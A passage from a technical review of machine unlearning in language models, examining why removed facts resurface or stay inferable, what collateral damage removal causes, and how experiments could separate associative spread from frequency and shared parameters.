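Shah and Le also rewrote prompts to test whether the entities in a prompt change recall, which a correlation can't show. They added entities to 100 low-scoring prompts and removed entities from 100 high-scoring ones. The table shows average recall before and after the rewriting.

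| | Replacement training | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, raised by adding names | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High score, lowered by removing names | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

The changes go in the same direction as the correlations. Recall rose with the number of names after replacement training and fell with it after gradient ascent.

A negative correlation should mean lower recall for high-score prompts, but with gradient ascent, recall before any rewriting was 0.37 for high-score prompts and 0.13 for low-score ones. The results by framing don't fit either, since appeals to authority had the highest average score and raised recall after gradient ascent in all eight combinations of model and subject. One possible explanation is that the high-score group contained many appeals to authority, which raise recall for some other reason, such as pressing the model to answer.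 The correlations would not reflect this because they leave out differences between framings. The table can't confirm this explanation because its averages combine all the framings.

The rewriting also changed how specific the sentences were, not only their connections. One low-score prompt was "Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during the battle." The new version named the spell, Harry, Ron, a house and a particular battle. Conversely, a sentence that named four students and Voldemort became "Several students gathered in a hidden room before the final battle." Nothing in the new sentence identifies the novels, so the collapse in recall after replacement training is unsurprising.

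The rise in recall to 0.62 after gradient ascent is much more surprising. A model can hardly recall Harry Potter in response to a prompt that could be about any school. The rise probably comes from how the judges measured recall. They saw only the response and had to say what percentage of it was "objectively verifiable". Their instructions didn't mention Harry Potter or senators, so a true statement about anything could count as recall, as could a name that the model had copied from the prompt.

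This suggests a simpler explanation than shared parameters. Gradient ascent may train a model to write badly whenever a prompt contains names from the forget set. Without those names, the model would write normally, and some of its output would be verifiable. That would explain both changes in the gradient ascent column. But neither this nor any other theory in which names reduce recall would explain why the low-score prompts started at only 0.13.

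Some rewrites also introduced errors. One changed a prompt about Ted Kennedy's vote against a bill to say that Paul Wellstone joined him in voting against the 2003 Medicare act, but Wellstone had died in 2002. Shah and Le used embeddings to check that the rewrites preserved the meaning, but this kind of check can miss such errors. A better test would keep the question the same, add one true cue at a time, and count only correct answers that are not in the prompt.

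### Predicting which prompts leak

Shah and Le also trained a classifier to predict whether a prompt would bring out factual content, and they report an AUC of up to 0.834. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen prompt that brings out such content than to one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they trained it on one subject and tested it on the other, the AUC fell to 0.69 for senators and 0.65 for Harry Potter.

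Little of this success can come from entanglement alone. The classifier used the score and three of the other measures, which correlated with the score at 0.97 or more. Used alone, these measures had an AUC of about 0.51, barely better than guessing. If a measure correlates positively with recall after one method and negatively after another, the two correlations can cancel out when the data are combined. Much of the classifier's success must therefore come from its other inputs, unless tiny differences between nearly identical measures matter a great deal.

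The close agreement between the measures is odd. One of them is the average number of times a prompt names each of its entities. A prompt that names ten characters once each has an average of 1, but its score could be nearly 10. The two could still correlate at 0.98 if most of the variation were between prompts that name someone and prompts that name nobody. In that case, the score would measure little more than whether a prompt mentions the subject.

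Model size is not a reliable predictor either. For Harry Potter, appeals to authority helped less in larger models, with correlations of −0.92 and −0.96 for the two methods. For senators, the correlation was +0.87 after replacement training and −0.12 after gradient ascent. Each correlation was based on only four models, and only one was statistically significant.

### Frequency without extra connections

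Central characters also appear most often in the novels, so the model has trained more on facts about them. This could make these facts easier to recall and harder to remove, regardless of their connections. To test the effect of connections, researchers have to hold frequency constant, for instance with a partial correlation.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, varied how often biographies appeared in training while keeping the number of facts the same. They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies. Every biography had the same kinds of facts, such as a birthday, a university and an employer, but one group's biographies appeared ten times as often as the others. The models also learned to answer questions about half of the people. By the end of training, they could answer about 80% of questions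 about the other half, regardless of how often those people's biographies had appeared.

Krishnan and colleagues then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about either the frequent or the infrequent group. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups, but the model kept some knowledge that these questions didn't detect. When given the beginning of a biography, it scored about 20 points higher at completing the employer for the frequent group.

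Frequent facts also survived better in the larger models, and after both gradient ascent and SimNPO, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers in a more controlled way. After being trained to answer "I don't know", the smallest model could still complete the biographies at least 98% of the time, whichever group it was meant to unlearn.

The pattern was similar for real facts. The training data for the model OLMo 7B is public, so Krishnan and colleagues could count how often a country and its capital, or a book and its author, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. The frequent facts were at least 100 times as common as the infrequent ones, which were consistently easier to remove. Even when the model stopped naming the right answers for frequent facts, its performance on true-or-false questions about them did not drop below 99%.

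ACT-R would predict this even without spreading activation, because practice raises a fact's base-level activation. Ten times as much practice, spread over the same period, adds ln(10), or about 2.3. In the earlier example with fans of 3, a second linked cue added only 0.45. An experiment that doesn't control for frequency could therefore easily miss the effect of convergence.

### Popular facts can fall further

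Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, asked a similar question about popularity, which they measured by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They trained each model on 11,600 questions about real facts, then tried to remove either the least popular or the most popular facts. They concluded that popular facts are harder to remove.

Their results for Llama 3.1 8B are less clear. They used four methods:

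- Gradient ascent, here without a penalty.
- Gradient difference, which adds normal training on the retain set.
- NPO, which lowers an answer's probability relative to the original model.
- RMU, which pushes the model's representations of the forget set in a random direction.

The table shows the results of removing 10% of the facts. Each number is the average share of the correct answer's words that the model still produced, in the right order. Good unlearning gives a low number for the removed facts and a high number for the retain set.

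| | Rare facts removed | Retain set | Popular facts removed | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| Gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |

Popular facts resisted gradient difference and RMU better than rare facts did, but fell much further under gradient ascent and NPO. Gradient ascent also badly damaged the retain set, so a fairer measure is the number of points removed per point of damage. This ratio was about 2.8 for rare facts and 1.4 for popular ones, so popular facts were not harder to remove overall, but removing them did more damage to the retain set for each point removed. For NPO, the ratios were nearly the same, at 3.9 and 3.7.

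How well a fact survives unlearning depends as much on the details of training as on its popularity. When Borisiuk and colleagues removed 15% of the facts by gradient ascent at their lowest learning rate, scores on popular facts fell to 0.499 while scores on rare ones stayed at 0.941. Doubling the learning rate reduced both to about 0.02 and also ruined performance on the retain set. The results for Gemma 7B were what the paper's title suggests. Gradient ascent lowered its scores on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but on popular ones only from 0.91 to 0.85. All the experiments used a single random seed, so we don't know how much the results would vary with other seeds.

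Llama may differ from OLMo partly because of the extra training before unlearning. Borisiuk and colleagues first trained their models on the facts they were about to remove, as Shah and Le did, whereas Krishnan and colleagues removed facts that OLMo already knew. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) examined this difference directly. They report that training on the forget set first made forgetting smoother and kept 10–50% more of the other knowledge. Without this step, unlearning was unstable and facts tended to come back. Results for recently trained facts may therefore not apply to a phone number that a model learned in its original training.

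Popularity, measured by page views, is also a poor proxy for the number of connections. A famous person, like Ted Kennedy in the human experiments, has more facts linked to them (a larger fan), but those facts are also better practised. Either difference could explain an effect of page views.

### Difficulty from a model's circuits

A measure based on the model's internals might avoid these problems. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's parts, such as attention heads and MLPs, that matter most for a particular output. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, used circuits to estimate how hard each fact would be to remove:

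1. Run unlearning several times and find the facts that it removes most easily and those that survive.
2. Go back to the original model and find one circuit for the easy facts and one for the hard facts.
3. Find the circuit for any other fact and compare it with these two.

The difficulty score is

difficulty = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

where s_E is the similarity of the fact's circuit to the easy circuit and s_H is its similarity to the hard one. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33, so the fact should be fairly easy to remove.

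Cheng and colleagues used the score to choose new forget sets from *TOFU*. They measured success as 100 minus the percentage overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. Success averaged over four unlearning methods was 57.8 for the benchmark's standard forget set, 43.7 for the hard set and 61.1 for the easy set. The selection score was almost uncorrelated with text length (−0.02).

This predictor is useful but partly circular. The hard circuit comes from facts that survived unlearning, and the hard set probably includes some of those facts, since they resemble their own circuit. The predictor also has little in common with an earlier measure of difficulty, which tests how much a fact's probability shifts after small random changes to the parameters. The two correlated at −0.27, so facts that are hard by one measure tend to be slightly easier by the other.

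The circuits don't support the idea that shared connections protect a fact. Facts that were easy to unlearn relied more on a small set of connections that many of them shared, while hard ones relied on a wider variety, each of which appeared in fewer circuits. Cheng and colleagues suggest that unlearning can remove easy facts by disrupting a few important connections, but that removing hard facts takes coordinated changes in many places. Shah and Le's explanation of gradient ascent also holds that sharing makes facts more vulnerable. However, a circuit consists of connections between parts of a model, not between facts, and nobody appears to have checked whether facts with many related facts have more widely spread circuits.

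### Enrichment as a predictor

Circuits for facts that were easy to unlearn had more connections among early MLPs, while circuits for hard facts had more connections between deeper layers and more direct connections to the output. Early MLPs also do much of the enrichment that Geva and colleagues found. Facts that depend heavily on enrichment may therefore be easier to remove, but Cheng and colleagues did not count the attributes that a subject activates.

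No published study appears to have used the attributes rate, or any other measure of enrichment before unlearning, to predict which facts survive. In the closest work, *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of removed facts after unlearning. They asked questions that pointed to one of *TOFU*'s invented authors without giving the name. They used the Jacobian lens to check whether any part of the name was among the top ten tokens at middle-to-late layers, counting only cases where the model did not write the name.

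The score compares the result after unlearning with results from two reference models, the original and one that had never seen the forget set. If the name appears for 80% of questions in the original, 20% in the model that never saw the forget set, and 62% after unlearning, the score is (62 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.7. Across 398 unlearned models and eight methods, the median score was 0.69, so the typical model had lost less than a third of this internal access.

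The score predicted which models would recover removed facts when trained further on some of the forgotten authors. Models with higher scores recovered more facts about the other authors (a correlation of +0.35) and needed fewer training steps (−0.70). When the researchers also looked for words from the answers, and compared only models unlearned with the same method, the correlation with recovery rose to +0.71.

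The score barely predicted which individual facts would return. Its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.56, and the best alternative, the probability of the answer before the further training, reached only 0.58. This is a problem for the claim that well-connected facts survive, which is about differences between facts, not between models.

Song and colleagues look for one author's name or a particular answer, so they do not measure the breadth of what a name activates. A test of enrichment would take subjects that the original model had seen equally often and measure the attributes rate for each before removing one fact about it. Even that might not predict which facts survive. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly disables a route that many facts share, and that a little further training reopens it for all of them. If so, the associations around a single fact may have little influence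 on whether it returns, even if they matter for retrieving it before unlearning.

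## How related facts restore what was removed, and what removal damages

Even when unlearning removes a fact completely, someone may be able to work it out from related facts still in the model. Removing those facts as well makes recovery harder, but it damages more of the model's other knowledge. We would expect both problems if knowledge were stored as a network of associations, because deleting one link leaves other routes between the same concepts, and changing one concept may affect its neighbours. On the evidence so far, however, logical inference explains recovery better than spreading activation does, and shared parameters explain the damage better.

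### Deducing a deleted fact

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example with an invented family. Suppose a model knows three facts:

1. Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
2. Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
3. Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.

If unlearning removes only fact 1, anyone who gets facts 2 and 3 from the model can still deduce fact 1 from the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's. The study treats this rule as certain, although it fails for stepchildren. Deep unlearning removes enough facts to block every such deduction, which here means removing fact 1 and either fact 2 or fact 3.

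In a semantic network, activation from *Camila* and *Wyatt* would still meet at *Xavier* after the direct link between them was removed. This would show only that Camila and Wyatt are related, not how. If Xavier were Camila's brother, Wyatt would be her nephew, but activation would still meet at *Xavier*. Recovering the right relation also requires a rule for inferring it from the remaining links.

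Association can favour the wrong answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists six kinds of reasoning that could recover removed knowledge, including elimination. For example, if an apple is either red or green and we learn that it isn't green, it must be red. But the sentence that rules out green also mentions it, which should make *green* more active.

Wu and colleagues tested deep unlearning with 400 family relations and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, plus 48 rules for deducing family relations. They trained four models on the facts and then tried to remove 55 family relations, one at a time, with four methods. They used two measures:

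- Recall is the share of a smallest sufficient set of facts that the method removed. If several sets would do, the one closest to complete removal counts. A method that removes only fact 1 in the example has a recall of 1/2.
- Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that the model still knows.

No method averaged 80% or more on both measures. Even with the best method for each model, reaching 80% recall also removed at least 23% of the other facts from Llama 2 7B, 26% from Llama 3 8B, 34% from GPT2-XL and 38% from Phi-1.5. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage, but blocking every way to deduce a single fact sometimes required removing more than ten facts.

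Wu and colleagues tested which facts remained in the model and applied the rules themselves. They therefore measured what an outsider could deduce from those facts, not what the model deduced, so their results don't depend on activation spreading inside the model.

### Clues that only suggest the answer

Real facts often support each other less strictly. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) chose 200 facts per model from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts, and removed them from Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then looked for chains of up to three facts that still connected the subject of a removed fact to its object. An OpenAI model rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the removed fact from those facts alone.

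The effectiveness of unlearning is the average proportional fall in this rating, so a fall from 5 to 4 counts as 0.2. In most cases, effectiveness was at least 20% lower when the judge considered related facts than when it considered only the model's answer about the removed fact.

In one case, the removed fact was that the architects B+H created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model's uncertainty about it rose from 0.25 to 1.13, on a scale where 1.58 means that "yes", "no" and "unknown" are equally likely. But the model still assigned fairly high probability to B+H being known for Brookfield Office Properties, and to that company owning Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the removed fact from these two.

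This case is closer to association than the family example because the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. An architect can be known for work with a company without having designed all its buildings. Facts the model was less sure of also helped the judge, much as several weak cues can converge on a target. But the judge, not the unlearned model, combined the clues. The model still had both supporting facts but was unsure of the removed one, so any activation that spread from them was too weak to restore it.

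Unlearning that did prevent inference often damaged nearby knowledge. The highest effectiveness in Llama 3 was 0.90, using gradient ascent combined with normal training on other facts. Afterward, the model gave the same answers as before to only 17.5% of questions about nearby facts that were irrelevant to the inference. The trade-off was less severe in one run with NPO, where effectiveness was 0.59 and 93.6% of nearby answers stayed the same.

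### Removing the supporting facts too

To make unlearning deeper, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, removed supporting facts from two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The 100 target facts were about Harry Potter characters, and each could be inferred from other facts in many ways. For example, a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that they have the same parents and infer it from that.

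They compared removing only the targets, removing the targets and all the supporting facts they found, and removing the targets and a minimum cut. A minimum cut is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every known route. A fact has more weight if the model is more confident of it. The table shows the results for gradient ascent. A route counts as fully weakened if the model gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score depends on how far the model's confidence in the route has fallen.

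| Facts removed | Qwen: routes weakened | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: routes weakened | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 79.9% | 88.5% | 55.2% | 88.8% |
| All supporting facts too | 96.3% | 70.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Minimum cut too | 92.6% | 74.5% | 69.0% | 90.5% |

Removing all the supporting facts severely damaged Gemma, and its score on a reasoning test also fell from 0.81 to 0. Removing only the minimum cut avoided this damage but left many more routes usable.

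The first row is the most interesting for spreading activation. Removing only the targets weakened Qwen's supporting routes by 80% but changed only about 11% of its other nearby answers. The damage seems concentrated along the routes between the two people in the removed fact. However, one wrong answer breaks a whole route, and some of the 100 targets may have been steps in each other's routes, so this is weak evidence that the damage spread along associations.

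The opposite happened when Wang and colleagues trained a small add-on to Qwen instead of changing all its parameters. Three of the five methods left the supporting routes stronger than before. The fan equation predicts this improvement, because removing one fact leaves more activation for the others. But two of these methods also trained the model on a retain set, which could have strengthened the supporting facts directly. Only plain NPO improved the routes without a retain set, and its improvement was the smallest of the three.

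### When further training brings facts back

Deleted facts can also return when nobody tries to recover them. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studies this in knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. Search and recommendation systems use them to rank possible facts. Each relation and each entity, such as a person or place, has its own row of numbers. In TransE, a common type, adding the row for *husband* to Camila's row should give something close to Xavier's row. Facts with closer matches rank higher.

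The researchers removed 10% of the facts from embeddings of two large networks and then continued ordinary training on other true facts, some of them new. They measured recovery by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by each deleted fact's rank, so a fact ranked fourth scores 0.25.

A deleted fact that rises in rank has not necessarily leaked. A model trained from scratch without fact 1 about Camila's family could still learn facts 2 and 3, and might rank fact 1 highly because it fits them. New facts could make it fit even better. Fazel and colleagues therefore gave the same further training to a model retrained without the deleted facts, and subtracted its recovery:

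leakage = rise in the unlearned model − rise in the retrained model

Suppose the score for deleted facts rises from 0.10 to 0.18 in the unlearned model and from 0.10 to 0.13 in the retrained one. The leakage is 0.08 − 0.03, or 0.05. Only this part is a failure, because the score also rises by 0.03 in the retrained model, which was never trained on the facts.

Deep unlearning sets a stricter standard, under which removal fails if there is still any way to recover the fact from the model. Some of the recovery that Wei and colleagues found might be acceptable under the retrained baseline, since a model that had never seen the removed facts could allow the same inferences. Someone who wants a private detail to be impossible to work out would need deep unlearning.

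Two existing unlearning methods leaked in every test, on both networks and with three types of embedding. Leakage for one method was equal to 31–134% of the knowledge that unlearning should have removed, and for the other it was 65–234%. A new method that accounts for further training reduced this to 10–72%. These figures show peak leakage in the worst of 48 training set-ups.

Deleted facts returned mainly because of changes to the entities' rows of parameters. To make the model forget that Camila's child is Wyatt, unlearning may move Camila's row, which also makes the model less sure who her husband is. Training on the fact about her husband moves the row back, which restores the deleted fact. Facts that share an entity help restore each other, so recovery follows the links in the network. This happens because the facts share parameters, and it does not require activation to pass from one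 fact to another.

This mechanism only partly applies to language models. Unlearning and later training can also change the same parameters in a language model, but the model has no separate row for Camila, so there is less reason to expect recovery to follow her links. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that when forgotten content returned after harmless training, similar sentence structure was a more consistent cause than a shared subject. If associations drove the recovery, facts about the same person should have had the larger effect.

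The baseline may also differ between invented and real subjects. Fazel and colleagues note that a language model retrained without facts about invented authors regains none of them from harmless training. Facts about real people and places are much easier to predict from one another, so a model retrained without them would probably regain some, though checking this for a large model would be expensive.

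### Ripple effects of editing

Research on how changing one fact affects others began with model editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the changes to related facts that an edit implies. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the model should also give Arabic as his main language. Editing methods usually got the edited fact right more than 90% of the time, but rarely got more than half of the implied changes right.

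Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried to explain this with a measure of how far two facts depend on the same parameters:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here P(a_x | q_x) is the probability of answer a_x to question q_x, and ∇P is its gradient, which lists how much a small change to each parameter would change that probability. The cosine is 1 if the same changes affect both facts in the same proportions, and close to 0 if the changes that affect one fact have little effect on the other. Its correlation with the success of ripple effects was as high as 0.85.

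Some of the models' mistakes rule out logical inference as the main mechanism. After the edit, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and often answered "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. Associations could produce both mistakes, because a strengthened link from DiCaprio to Syria would affect the answer whatever the question. Shared parameters could also produce them, and the gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar.

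Edits made in English or Chinese tended not to carry over to the other language, and the gradients for the two versions were almost unrelated. An association between meanings should have carried over, as the one between koalas and eucalyptus apparently did from Hebrew to English. The result therefore fits shared parameters better than an association between meanings.

Qin and colleagues note that they found a correlation and did not establish a cause. Their measure also had no significant correlation with the results when related facts should have stayed the same. It may help predict which facts change along with an edit, but it doesn't predict collateral damage.

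### Gaps left by unlearning

Unlearning can damage harmless knowledge in ways that standard tests miss. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) used four methods to remove harmful content from models with about 7 billion parameters. They took keywords from the forget set, wrote harmless questions about them, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 10. The table compares the fall in this score with the fall on MT-Bench, a general test that also uses a ten-point scale. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant answers and normal training on a retain set.

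| Method | Fall on related questions | Fall on MT-Bench | Related answers with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 3.8 | 1.6 | 38.5% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty | 5.0 | 1.2 | 75.2% |
| NPO with retain training | 3.6 | 0.7 | 31.7% |
| RMU | 3.4 | 0.3 | 45.7% |

None of the original models' answers to the related questions received the lowest score. After RMU, one model could not coherently explain how virology relates to medicine, although its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen only from 0.585 to 0.574.

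The damage was much greater near the forget set, which the fan equation does not predict. Shared parameters could explain the damage. But the related questions contained keywords from the forget set by design, so the models may simply have learned to answer badly whenever those words appeared. Gradient ascent may have taught models to do the same with names from Harry Potter.

Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for questions on broader topics that the unlearned models would answer badly. Between 82% and 99% of the questions it found received the lowest score. The search kept only questions that had already produced very poor answers, so these figures don't estimate how often unlearned models fail. They do show that some gaps lie outside the keywords of the forget set, which is hard to explain by association with the removed content alone.

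The gaps were difficult to repair. Training one unlearned model on the questions it had failed improved its answers to them, but new searches found more gaps. Some of the harmful content also returned, appearing in 10% of responses to the forget set with one form of repair and 90% with another. Restoring harmless knowledge could easily restore harmful knowledge if the two share parameters.

### Predicting damage before unlearning

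Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, asked whether we can tell in advance what unlearning will damage. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After each round of unlearning, they measured the rise in the model's perplexity, which is a measure of how badly it predicts a text. The rise is given as a ratio, so 2 means that perplexity doubled.

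With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, the average ratio was 5.20 for the forget set, 3.80 for other passages on the same topic and 2.42 for passages on other topics. The order was the same for both models and all three methods tested, though the ratios were far smaller with the two gentler methods.

In a multiple-choice test of one combination of model and method, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set (the text that unlearning was meant to remove), 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. By this measure, topic made little difference to the collateral damage, and accuracy on other topics fell almost a third as much as on the forget set.

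To predict the damage, Su and colleagues compared each forget set with the text at risk, using

damage ratio = log(perplexity ratio of the text at risk) / log(perplexity ratio of the forget set)

A ratio of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means as much damage as on the forget set. The ratio calculated from Llama's average figures is about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

The predictors used only features of the two sets of text, such as length, vocabulary and embeddings from a separate small model. The strongest feature was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. The further apart they were, the less damage there was. The predictors' accuracy is hard to judge because the paper's figures conflict. For topics left out of the predictor's training, the paper reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for one method across both models. A later comparison in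 the paper supposedly used the same procedure, but it gives 0.59 for that method in Llama. In that comparison, distance alone did as well as all the features together for this method, but worse for the other two.

Damage from removal declines with embedding distance, much as activation weakens as it spreads. But embedding distance measures how similar texts are, not how many links separate their concepts, and less activation at a distance does not imply less damage there. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern using distances between the model's own representations. Overlapping representations would produce this pattern even if no activation passed between concepts.

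#### The same text with less sharing

All these studies compare different facts or texts, which may differ in frequency, wording and many other ways. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, changed the model instead. They trained six small models, with 254 million parameters each, on English Wikipedia. For part of the training, biology articles could update only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer. The share of training under this restriction ranged from none in the first model to all in the last. Models restricted for longer tended to end up with more distinct representations of biology and other subjects.

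The researchers then made every model unlearn biology with the same three methods. For the same amount of forgetting, two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to knowledge of other subjects in the models that kept biology most separate. With the third, the damage was only 1.3 times smaller, a difference within the margin of error.

This is the best evidence that shared structure inside a model causes collateral damage. All six models learned from the same articles, so a network of associations built from that text would be the same for all six and would predict equal damage. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may also have changed other properties of the models. They tested only one subject, in models far smaller than today's chatbots. They measured how well the models predicted text, so the experiment does not show which individual facts were lost.

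## How to separate associative spread from simpler explanations

Most of the evidence on associative spread compares words or facts that differ in several ways at once. A name that activates many associations is usually also common in the training data, and a question that mentions more related people gives the model more clues. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the breadth of enrichment predicts leakage or failed unlearning. Open models make such a test possible, but it would have to control for these differences.

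### Fixing the prediction

Researchers should write down the expected sign of an effect before collecting data. For leakage, the sign depends on the outcome measured, because broader enrichment should affect more answers in total but could weaken any single association, such as *eucalyptus* after *koalas*.

Convergence and fan predict opposite effects in unlearning. Enrichment measures what a subject leads to, which is closer to fan, so the natural prediction is that breadth makes a fact easier to remove, contrary to the usual claim about well-connected facts. The prediction also has to be specific to an unlearning method, because the correlation in the Harry Potter study was positive after one method and negative after another.

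### Real and invented subjects

A sample of real subjects should include exceptions to the usual link between fame and breadth, because typical celebrities and typical unknowns alone can't separate breadth from frequency. Lee Harvey Oswald, for example, appears in a great deal of text, but mostly in connection with one event. An obscure inventor who also painted and held public office would appear in little text, but across several topics.

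With invented subjects, researchers can set the number of links themselves. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, made up companies with random names such as Empblq LLC and connected them by contracts, each with 20 facts. They trained three models on the contracts and removed one contract with five methods. In one case the two companies had eight and seven contracts, and in the other they had eight and one. Removing the better-connected contract gave a worse trade-off between forgetting and damage in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and method. (The paper says all 15, but its own figures show one exception.)

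A company's fan is the number of contracts associated with it, so this result contradicts the fan equation. But companies with more contracts also appear in more training text, and this comparison used only one contract of each kind. A test with three groups of invented people would separate the effect of fan from the effect of frequency in training text. The numbers in the table are made up.

| Group | Facts per person | Repetitions of each fact | Neutral mentions of the name | Total mentions |
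|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 16 | 10 | 0 | 160 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 120 | 160 |

A neutral mention is a sentence such as "Ada Brandt is the next name on the list." Groups B and C differ in the number of facts but not in how often the name or any one fact appears in training. Groups A and C differ only in how often the name appears. If enrichment at the names is no broader in B than in C, the training has not produced the difference the experiment depends on.

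Recent projects supply parts of this design. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted invented biographies into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and randomly chose whether each one appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Frequency therefore doesn't depend on fame, and researchers can use the people with no biography in the data to measure how often a model guesses correctly. However, every biography has the same nine attributes, so the number of links doesn't vary. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes models trained on fictional entities linked in the same pattern as those in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

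Invented data may not behave like real text. Random company names probably don't activate much before training, whereas real names do. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) presents documents about fictional events, written in the style of web pages, and describes how hard it is to make them realistic. The unlearning benchmark *GONE* (2026) uses real Wikidata facts instead and tests their neighbours up to a set number of links away. Its links come from a database, so a model may not have learned all of them. The best plan is to use invented subjects to test whether breadth has an effect, and real ones to test whether the effect is large enough to matter.

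### Measuring breadth before the outcome

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, developed an alternative to the attributes rate. They measured how much more an MLP's update at a word supports that word's own associations than those of a different word, leaving out the right answer and any words in the prompt. In "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is", they could measure enrichment at *Computers* as well as at *Germany*. In all five open models they tested, the updates at irrelevant words favoured those words' own associations, so these models enrich irrelevant words too. This doesn't establish that words with more enrichment do more harm.

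The choice of layer can change the result. In GPT-2 XL, using associations from Wikipedia, the measure for subjects was 0.040 at the first layer and −0.044 at the last. A researcher should therefore choose the layer using a separate set of subjects. The association lists should also be of equal length. Measuring each subject in several neutral sentences shows how consistent the scores are. For unlearning, the researcher has to measure the scores before removing anything from the model.

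### Measuring the outcome

The measure of leakage must not depend on the same words as the measure of breadth. If breadth is the number of words associated with koalas, and leakage is an answer's similarity to *koalas*, the two may correlate because they measure much the same thing. One solution is to measure breadth with half of the associated words and leakage with the other half. Another is to measure leakage with human raters, as Gonen and colleagues did, or with the kind of forced choice between two stories that Holtzman and West used.

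Counting a specific answer is better still. Chen and colleagues asked models for the likely gender of someone who had only "walked past a cosmetics store". Across concepts associated with women, the share of female answers rose from 14.2% with a control sentence to 34.8%. Gender-neutral concepts also moved pronoun probabilities slightly towards female words, so neutral concepts are needed as a second baseline.

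In unlearning experiments, researchers should measure whether the model gives an exact answer that is not in the prompt. They should also compare subjects at the same level of damage to the retain set, since a harsher unlearning run removes more knowledge of every kind.

### Four rival explanations

#### Frequency in the training data

Frequency is the most serious alternative explanation. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that model size and topic frequency together account for about 60% of the variation in factual recall across 16 models. A measure of breadth has to explain variation that these two factors do not.

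String search is an unreliable way to count how often a text mentions an entity. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team "the Bills" or "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones, and trained 12 models on the text, the largest with only 1 billion parameters. More than 97% of the passages they retrieved for an entity were correct, while string search fell as low as 27% when it had to return many passages.

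Among larger models, the OLMo family has public training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted about 10,000 terms in 2 trillion tokens in roughly a day, using 900 processors. They then tested how well one linear rule could turn subjects into answers inside the model, such as countries into their largest cities. The rule's success correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and answer occurred together, and less strongly with the frequency of either one alone (0.66 and 0.59). An internal property of a model can thus largely reflect word counts. A test of breadth needs both joint and individual counts, usually as logarithms, because each further mention matters less than the one before.

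#### Similarity of meaning

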